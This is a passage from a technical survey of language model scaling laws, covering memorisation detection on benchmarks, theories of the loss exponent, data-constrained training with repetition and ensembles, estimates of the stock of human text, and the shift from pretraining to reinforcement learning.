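Arbuzov and colleagues assume that key tokens become a smaller share of the text as it grows. The 9% figure does not support this assumption, because a constant share gives the exponential decay in the first row. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark, and that they have not fitted the slower forms of decay to data.

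They also cite majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and its most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. But voting would also help if errors compounded exponentially within each answer, provided the wrong answers differed. The better objection to the original argument is that many errors are harmless or can be corrected later, which the formula 0.99^n does not account for.

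### Detecting memorised text by comparing samples

A model rarely writes the same long text twice. If it gives the tokens it chooses an average probability of 95%, the chance of producing the same 100 tokens again is about 0.6%. Repeated outputs can therefore be a sign of memorisation, and *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on this idea.

The test measures the token edit distance between one answer in which the model always chooses the most likely token and each of 50 answers sampled with some randomness. A sampled answer counts as a near-copy if its distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample, with that length capped at 100 tokens. The test flags the question as memorised if more than 1% of the samples are near-copies, so one out of 50 is enough.

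The test doesn't need the model's probabilities or its training data. It also compares the model's answers with each other rather than with the published solution, so it can detect memorisation of a reworded version.

To check the method, Dong and colleagues trained four models on test questions mixed with other data in different proportions. In one example, 0.35% of samples matched the most likely answer exactly before this training, and the share was more than 20 times higher after the model had been trained on the questions once. Across all cases, the method correctly identified whether a model had been trained on a question 71.5% of the time for programming and 70.6% for maths. The best of the other methods they tried reached 56.3% and 65.6%.

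Dong and colleagues then applied a stricter version to ChatGPT, flagging a programming question only if more than 20% of the samples were identical to the likeliest answer:

| Questions | Flagged, earlier version | Flagged, later version | Solved, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, a well-known public set | 23.8% | 41.5% | 72.5% |
| HumanEval, reworded and translated | 9.8% | 11.0% | 46.8% |
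| Problems published after the training cutoff | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |

The drop after rewording suggests that ChatGPT had memorised some of the original questions. The zero for new problems is less informative, because ChatGPT solved few of them and a model tends to give more varied answers when it does not know the solution. An easy programming question may also have only one natural answer, which a model could repeat without having seen it before. Long identical passages of fiction would be much stronger evidence, because a model that had not memorised a story could continue it in many ways.

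The same comparison can partly correct inflated test scores. Dong and colleagues removed duplicates and all samples within two edits of the most likely answer, then scored the rest. For a model trained on the programming questions 20 times, this reduced the share of correct answers from 93.0% to 30.8%. The model had scored 21.9% before this training, so the correction removed most of the inflation. The correction lowered that earlier score by only one percentage point, to 20.9%.

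## Explaining the slope of the loss curve

In a scaling law with a floor, the exponent determines what fraction of the reducible loss each tenfold increase in data removes. Researchers usually find the exponent by fitting a curve to the losses of trained models, but the fit doesn't explain its value. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from two statistics of the training text, for models that have too little data rather than too few parameters.

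### How more data makes longer contexts useful

A model can learn to use a distant token only if the relationship between that token and the next one can be distinguished from chance in its training text. Suppose tokens A and B each make up 1% of a text. If they were unrelated, A followed by B would make up 0.01% of all pairs of tokens at a given distance. Suppose the true share is 0.012%. Then 250,000 pairs would include about 30 such cases instead of 25. Random variation in a count of 25 is about √25 = 5, so the relationship is barely detectable. If the excess were half as large, detecting it would take a million pairs, with 110 cases instead of 100 and a random variation of 10. Halving the strength of a correlation therefore quadruples the data needed to detect it.

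Cagnetta and colleagues calculate this excess for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and arrange the results in a matrix. Its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix, falls with distance n roughly as n^−β. The random error from P training tokens is roughly proportional to 1/√P. Setting the two equal gives the longest context that the model can learn to use, called the prediction horizon:

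n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is how quickly the conditional entropy Hₙ approaches the entropy rate H∞ as the context grows. The theory assumes a power law, as in the general form of Hilberg's conjecture:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ

If the model makes nearly perfect use of everything within the horizon, its loss is about the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

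L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is γ/(2β). For example, if β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, ten times as much data makes the horizon 3.7 times longer, which leaves 65% of the reducible loss. Gains become more expensive for two reasons. Relationships with more distant tokens take more data to learn, and those tokens also reveal less about the next one.

The formula holds only if the model learns to use the tokens within the horizon faster than the horizon expands. If the errors within the horizon shrink with an exponent smaller than γ/(2β), that smaller exponent determines the slope instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and in models that count short sequences of tokens. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2026) also connects data with context, concluding that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length.

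### Predictions for two collections of text

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, and γ by training models on as much of each collection as possible and measuring how the loss fell over the first few tokens of context. The estimate of γ therefore depends on trained models, but not on the relationship between loss and amount of data that the theory is meant to predict. They then trained new models on different amounts of text, checking that larger models would not do better.

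| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the first eight points of the loss curve (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the reducible loss, at the predicted exponent | 42 times as much | 136 times as much |

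The predictions match the fitted exponents on both collections. The match on WikiText is weaker evidence because the predicted range is wide and the central estimate of γ depends on only three points.

A second test compared the curves of loss against data for different context lengths. According to the theory, these curves have the same shape and should coincide after multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β). They roughly did. For a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, however, they coincided best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. With a β of 0.65, the formula would give a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

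The formula includes the entropy rate, but the fits do not subtract it from the loss. If the entropy rate is positive, the fitted γ and the fitted data exponent are both too low, and the table overstates the data needed to halve the reducible loss. The relationship between the exponents could still hold, because ignoring the entropy rate lowers both by about the same factor when they are measured at similar losses. The match therefore supports the proposed mechanism but does not show how much of the loss is reducible.

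The fitted exponent for TinyStories also falls as the fit includes more points, from 0.177–0.195 with five to 0.149–0.175 with twelve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the curve to flatten as the horizon approaches the model's context limit, but a positive entropy rate would also flatten it.

### Longer contexts and larger models

In these experiments, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. The exponent may differ at that scale. On WikiText, the correlations already depart from the fitted power law beyond about 32 tokens.

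Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested the assumption about entropy on much longer documents. They measured how much doubling the context reduced the loss of four open models, which estimates Hₙ − H₂ₙ. The unknown entropy rate cancels in this difference, so the test does not depend on a fitted value for it. If uncertainty falls as n^−γ, the gain from each doubling also falls as n^−γ. With the γ of TinyStories, each doubling would bring 80% of the gain from the one before. Lufkin and colleagues report that the gain fell as a power law across all the lengths they measured, which supports the assumption about entropy but does not test the formula for the data exponent.

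The evidence for a power law is mixed. De Giuli found that the losses of Llama and Qwen3 initially fall faster than a power law as context grows. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so an apparent power law may reflect the limited length of the text rather than its long-run behaviour.

Cagnetta and colleagues do not predict how loss falls with the number of parameters. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive such a law for a much simpler predictor that uses only the previous token. It represents each token by a fixed random list of numbers, and the length of the list limits what the predictor can learn. When token frequencies follow a power law, the error above the minimum can fall as a power law of that length. The predicted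 curves closely match experiments on two collections of English text, but a predictor that uses only one token of context can't show how parameters help a model use longer contexts.

### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from word frequencies and derives a limit on how quickly loss can fall. The argument has four steps:

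1. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to k^−a, where a is slightly greater than 1.
2. A word with probability p typically first appears after about 1/p words. A text of t words therefore contains most words for which k^−a is greater than 1/t, which gives about t^(1/a) different words. This is Heaps' law. Writing b for 1/a, new words appear at a rate proportional to t^(b−1).
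3. Suppose that each new word also reveals a fact that the earlier text did not determine. The total entropy then includes a part that grows at least as fast as t^b, as in Hilberg's hypothesis.
4. A model trained on t words cannot know facts that have not yet appeared. Its loss must therefore exceed the entropy rate by at least an amount proportional to t^(b−1).

The last step means that the data exponent can be at most 1 − b. Similarly, a model that can store only n facts does best to store the n most common, and the remaining facts have a total probability proportional to n^(−(1−b)/b). The exponent for model size can therefore be at most (1 − b)/b.

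The mathematics depends on several assumptions:

- Words must not cluster too strongly. If one use of a word greatly raises the chance of another, new words appear more slowly than Zipf's law suggests. Real words do come in bursts, so language may need a weaker version of this condition.
- Each token must split into a reference and a fact, as in the Santa Fe process, where a token names a question and gives its answer. The facts must be independent of the order in which the text refers to them. Dębowski calls this representation highly idealised.
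- The number of parameters and the amount of computing power must limit the information in the trained model. Dębowski considers this reasonable for parameters but fragile for computing power.
- The loss is the highest average loss on any later stretch of text, not the average over an ordinary test set.

An estimate from text compression puts b at about 0.8, which limits the exponents to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Dębowski compares these limits with the exponents of 0.095 and 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Those exponents are within the limits, but they come from formulas with no constant term, while the limits apply to loss above the entropy rate. The Chinchilla formula is a better comparison because it has a constant term. Its exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size both exceed the limits, and b would have to be at most 0.72 to allow them. The estimate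 of b may be too high, the assumptions behind the limits may not hold for web text, or the fitted exponents may not hold at larger scales.

This derivation does not require correlations to decline in any particular way. In Cagnetta and colleagues' notation, 1 − b is γ, so the data exponent can be at most γ. For TinyStories, that limit is 0.325, while the transformers' fitted exponent was about 0.18. Their theory suggests that the gap arises because a transformer needs training text proportional to n^1.76 to learn to use a context of n tokens, whereas an ideal learner could use n tokens of training text as effectively as n tokens of context. The comparison is rough because it treats TinyStories, a collection of separate stories, as one continuous text.

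### A rival theory with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents do not depend on the statistics of the text. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. As predictions approach near-certainty, the training signal becomes weaker in a way that makes the loss fall with training time to the power −1/3, whatever the text. The number of numbers representing each token (the width m) and the number of layers (ℓ) limit the model separately:

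L = L₀ + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss and D is the amount of training data. The kind of text affects the coefficients but not the exponents, so halving the part of the loss that depends on data would always take eight times as much data.

This formula fits the Chinchilla runs well. Fitting the data exponent freely to those runs gave 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the corrected fit, on either side of 1/3. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in their main fits and excluded runs with little training data, so the good fit shows that 1/3 is possible but doesn't rule out other exponents. They call the idea a hypothesis that needs more verification.

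The lower exponents for TinyStories and WikiText do not refute a universal value of 1/3 either, because those fits omit the constant. The two theories may also apply to different situations. Liu and Gore's exponent comes from training time and carries over to data when a model sees each token about once, because more data then means more training. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by data. Fitting the TinyStories and WikiText losses with a constant would test the universal value more directly. Data exponents that still differed would be evidence against it.

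### Splitting the loss by the rank of the right token

The total loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because only one component of the loss follows a power law, and that component makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models.

At each position, they count how many tokens the model considered more likely than the right one. This count, e, is 0 if the right token ranked first. Let pₑ be the share of positions with count e, and let Qₑ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the right token at those positions. The average cost within each group is −log Qₑ, so

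loss = −Σ pₑ log Qₑ

The Qₑ need not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum C gives qₑ = Qₑ / C, which do. Replacing Qₑ with C × qₑ, then adding and subtracting Σ pₑ log pₑ, gives

loss = −Σ pₑ log pₑ + Σ pₑ log (pₑ / qₑ) − log C

The first term is the error-entropy, which is low when the right token almost always has the same rank. The second is self-alignment, the KL divergence between how often the right token has each rank and the model's rescaled probabilities. The formula subtracts confidence, which is log C, so higher confidence lowers the loss.

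Suppose a model predicts four tokens. In two cases, it ranks the right token first, with a probability of 1/2 each time. In another, it ranks the right token second, with a probability of 1/4, and in the remaining case, it ranks the right token third, with a probability of 1/8.

| Tokens ranked above the right one | Share p | Probability Q | Rescaled probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
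| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/7 |

The average loss is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.75 bits. The error-entropy is 1.50 bits, self-alignment adds 0.06, and the last term adds 0.19 because C is 7/8.

Yan and colleagues consider rank a more robust measure than probability, because common ways of adjusting a model's output change the probabilities but not their order. But rank leaves out differences that matter for prediction. In the "tea" example, the overconfident predictor ranks the words in the same order as the perfect one, so both have the same error-entropy, even though the overconfident one's loss is more than twice as high.

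### Fits to 32 models

Yan and colleagues measured the components on Wikipedia, web pages from C4 and code from GitHub, using 32 published models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each component's absolute value against the logarithm of model size. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains, first for the total loss and then for error-entropy.

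| Models | Wikipedia | C4 | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.973 / 0.975 | 0.949 / 0.953 | 0.988 / 0.990 |
| Pythia | 0.945 / 0.977 | 0.993 / 0.983 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
| GPT-2 | 0.958 / 0.973 | 0.989 / 0.987 | 0.072 / 0.926 |
| All 32 | 0.842 / 0.863 | 0.870 / 0.901 | 0.674 / 0.723 |

Error-entropy fits better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but usually only slightly. On C4, the total loss fits better for both Pythia and GPT-2. The only large advantage is for GPT-2 on GitHub, where the line is fitted to at most five models.

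The claim that only error-entropy follows a power law holds for the 32 models taken together, where R² is at most 0.36 for self-alignment and 0.05 for confidence. Within a single model family, these other components sometimes follow a power law closely too. R² is 0.94 both for self-alignment in Qwen on Wikipedia and for confidence in GPT-2 on C4.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) studies a simpler score based on rank, the share of positions at which the correct token ranks first. The negative logarithm of this share falls as a power law in model size, with nearly the same exponent as the loss. The paper shows that both trends could follow from one gradual change in the distribution of ranks. This suggests that ranks and probabilities improve together as models grow, so a good power-law fit for one does not show that it causes the other.

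### Whether error-entropy explains the slowdown

Yan and colleagues report that error-entropy accounts for nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They conclude that the components of the loss that do not scale make up a growing share of it as models get larger, which slows its decline.

A constant floor would also cause a slowdown, and they do not rule it out. They mention that other researchers add a constant to the power law, but they leave it out of their own fits, so they never compare the two explanations. A floor can have a large effect. With Chinchilla's constants and unlimited data, the apparent exponent for model size falls from 0.076 at 400 million parameters to 0.016 at 70 billion.

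Error-entropy must also have a floor. It is Shannon's upper bound with a model in place of the human guesser, so (ignoring ties in rank) it cannot fall below the conditional entropy. For example, if the next token is always one of three, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perfect predictor has an error-entropy of 1.49 bits. This is its entire loss, because the other two components are zero. Error-entropy cannot follow a pure power law indefinitely, because the power law would eventually fall below this minimum.

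Another problem is that components that stay constant slow the percentage decline in loss only if their sum is positive, and the confidence term is subtracted. For example, on the text from Shannon's guessing game in which some letters are certain and others are evenly split among two, four or eight possibilities, a perfect predictor's loss of 1.10 bits is 1.87 bits of error-entropy plus 0.21 of self-alignment minus 0.98 of confidence. In a model whose error-entropy falls by 20%, from 3.0 to 2.4 bits, the loss falls by 17% if the other components add a constant 0.5 bits, but by 24% if they subtract 0.5 bits. The fits use absolute values, so they do not show which case applies.

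A fairer test would include a constant in the fits to both the loss and the error-entropy, then compare how well each fit predicts larger models that were left out of it. Until someone does this, a floor is the simpler explanation for the slowdown. Liu and Gore already found that a formula with a constant fits the losses of the Pythia models well, and Pythia is one of the families that Yan and colleagues tested.

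## Training when new text runs short

More data lowers the loss only while developers can find new text. If the supply stops growing, the loss levels off above its irreducible value, however large the models become. The gap depends on how much text there is and how much a training method can learn from it.

### Larger models with the same data

In the Chinchilla formula, the data term B / D^β is 0.163 nats for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens and does not change with model size. The table gives the loss the formula predicts, in nats per token, when only the model grows and when the data grow in proportion to it.

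| Parameters | Always 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 1.87 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.85 | 1.69 |

Even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 1.85 if it were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 280 billion parameters could match that with 5.6 trillion tokens.

### The value of repeated text

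Developers who run out of new text can train on the old text again. Each pass through the text is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. When they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than when they trained the same model for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

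To describe how repeated text loses value, they replaced the D of the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives these values, as multiples of U:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent amount of new text |
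|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 |

Repeating a collection of text can therefore help at most as much as adding 15 new collections of the same size. Repeating Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would reduce the data term from 0.163 to 0.075 nats at best.

D′ always rises with R, so the formula cannot describe cases where repetition makes a model worse. In the experiments, some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, got worse at predicting new text partway through training. This is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularisation, a group of techniques for limiting overfitting, could prevent it.

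### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by estimating the lowest loss developers could reach with limited text and unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

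The most important change was stronger weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step and so discourages a model from fitting accidents in the text. For the largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. After Kim and colleagues had tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the loss fell steadily with size:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

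Here N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is only 0.04 nats above 3.43, so a larger model would help very little.

Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss by training several models on the same text, each with different starting values and a different order of the data, and averaging their raw scores for each token. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to bring the loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model. This may be because each model learns only some of the useful patterns, and averaging combines them.

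An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to process the text. Distillation reduces this compute by training a single new model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble.

| Method, with 200 million tokens of web text | Loss, nats per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
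| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from eight | 3.36 | Measured |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size. The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That loss was extrapolated, first to unlimited ensemble members and then to unlimited model size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

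They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated each method to unlimited data. The fitted floors were all between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. On these curves, a loss of 3.17 is more than 1.2 nats above the floor, and halving that gap would take 18 to 20 times as much text. Better training therefore lowers the loss at any given amount of data, as more text would, but doesn't change the value that the loss approaches.

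If the curves continue in parallel, developers with trillions of tokens could also get a fivefold gain. The experiments are too small to establish this, since 100 trillion tokens is more than 60,000 times their largest collection. Each curve also has three constants fitted to only four data points.

Ensembles may have an advantage only when text is very scarce. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three models with a single larger model that had the same total number of parameters and the same training data. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Kim and colleagues had repeated their text for many epochs with strong weight decay, conditions that favour ensembles.

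Developers could save computing power by training one model partway and then continuing it as several copies. But the copies make similar errors, so averaging them helps less than averaging models trained separately. According to a formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to small character-level models, sharing the first half of training loses about 63% of the benefit of averaging.

### Experiments from 2026

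*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. As its title indicates, the paper favours diffusion models when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, traced most of this advantage to weak regularisation of the ordinary models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens:

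| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on their loss, so the second row doesn't show that ordinary models are better.

Hiding random tokens still helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from the full text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The average gain was small, but the loss fell by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of tokens and rose by at least 1 nat on 5.4%.

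The same study found a fault in the Chinchilla formula. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in small and large models. But in experiments with 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, extra text helped large models more. Xu and colleagues' alternative formula links the two terms and fits these runs much better. The loss of 1.85 calculated above for unlimited parameters is therefore only a rough illustration, particularly if developers repeat the text.

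*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) keeps the Chinchilla formula but adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with repetition. The new formula predicts that, beyond a threshold that depends on the amount of data, another epoch does more harm than good and a larger model is a better use of computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues, by contrast, had recommended increasing epochs faster than parameters. Strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%, so the best number of epochs depends on the training method as well as the text.

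The best number of repetitions also depends on how the amount of training changes with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which this number rose slightly with model size when training tokens per parameter stayed the same. This differs from the usual expectation that larger models tolerate less repetition because they overfit faster.

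### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model write new training text, from scratch or by paraphrasing existing documents. A model's output cannot contain facts about the world that its training data and input lack, but it can help another model learn more from the same data. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a model with 300 million parameters trained on both the original text and text generated by another model of the same size. Its loss matched the 3.43 that they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

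*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes one scaling law for repetition, paraphrasing and distillation. It treats the results of all three as tokens derived from a fixed collection of text and estimates how effective each method is. The law distinguishes three situations, in which the main limit is computing power, the original data or the size of the model. Training on derived tokens uses more computing power on the same text, so it helps most before the original data or the size of the model becomes the main limit.

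Sometimes only one kind of text is scarce, such as text in a language with few speakers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) models training on a mix of scarce text and plentiful text of another kind. It cites evidence that good text in a second language can partly replace text in the first. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural language.

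### How much human text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. The latest revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The calculation starts with the web pages that search engines index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate is 510 trillion tokens. They then make two adjustments:

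- Only 10% to 40% of the text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on without noticeably harming the model.
- Repeating text makes it worth three to five times as much. The upper end is well below the 15 times that some fits allow, because developers rarely train for that many epochs.

Twenty percent of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion unique tokens, and using them three or four times gives 300 trillion to 400 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes the benefit of repetition, so multiplying it by the gains in the first table on repeated text would count that benefit twice.

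The first version of the estimate, from 2022, put the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. The revision raised this figure because later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that repeating the data for a few epochs does little harm. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the 2022 estimate of the total supply.

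Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central estimate. Training at 20 tokens per parameter with computing power C uses

D = √(20C / 6)

tokens, which follows from the approximation C = 6ND. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, D is about 400 trillion. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach the limit sooner. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, the date would be 2027.

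Developers could still make progress then by enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as ordinary scaling would with up to about 100 times the computing power. The figure depends strongly on the fitted constants. For a model that starts at 20 tokens per parameter, the constants in the original Chinchilla paper give a factor of about 8, while the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 80. In the corrected fit, model size accounts for more of the reducible loss, so enlarging the model helps more.

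Other sources of human text seem less promising. Social media and private messages may contain on the order of a quadrillion tokens each, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single developer has access to all of them. Ten million people writing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Synthetic text costs much less. By one report, OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Synthetic text works best for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Training repeatedly on unchecked output can make a model's text more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces this.

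### The shift away from pretraining

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts the model for particular uses. For years, each major version of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

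The main reason was that developers could improve performance with less computing power. Most had used about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on post-training. From about September 2024, they found effective ways to expand post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Models trained this way write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing power each time someone asks a question.

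Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The factor of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks. It is based on performance on tasks, so it doesn't imply that the smaller model predicts ordinary text equally well.

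Some observers concluded that pretraining had reached diminishing returns. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* mentions a few people talking about the end of the pretraining paradigm. In Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You suggests that OpenAI was disappointed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

The other explanation is that pretraining still worked as expected but other improvements were temporarily cheaper. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how much benchmark scores usually improve with more pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, released within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark scores improved at least as much as this estimate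 predicted. But it came out about two years after GPT-4, so better data and training methods may account for part of the improvement.

Both explanations can be true, because a scaling law with a floor predicts diminishing returns. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times the computing power, divided equally between model size and data, lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.86 nats, or about 4%. A model could follow the curve exactly and still be a poor investment if reinforcement learning offered a larger improvement for less money. The decision to train a smaller model is therefore weak evidence that the loss had stopped falling.

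### Whether pretraining is growing again

Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training compute, growth at that rate would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a shortage of good text or suitable reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

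Evidence from 2026 leaves it unclear whether pretraining has started growing again. In September, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of those operations had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the amount at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the supply of text to run out. Training on ten times as many tokens at the same ratio would require a hundred times as much computing power. At the average growth rate since 2020, about fivefold a year, that increase would take just under three years.

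Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include training, research experiments and running models for customers. Media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, so a larger budget does not necessarily mean more pretraining.

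Developers also withhold information that would help outsiders judge how close they are to running out of text. OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each from estimates of computing power, assuming that the developers followed the Chinchilla approach. If the developers used smaller models and more text, the true figures would be higher.

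## What a lower loss says about capability

Models can keep becoming more capable even as their loss curve flattens. With the original Chinchilla constants, ten times as much computing power lowers Chinchilla's loss by only 4%, but the reducible part of that loss by 29%. Much of the remaining loss comes from choices between words such as "beat" and "defeated", which a model doesn't need to predict to answer a question correctly or write a working program. Researchers have compared models' losses with their benchmark scores to study how much capability improves as loss falls.

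### Loss and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 base models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They defined "intelligence" as the average score on 12 benchmarks. For each area of ability, they measured every model's bits per character on recent text of a similar kind, using a context of 1,900 tokens.

| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation between average score and bits per character |
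|---|---|---|---|
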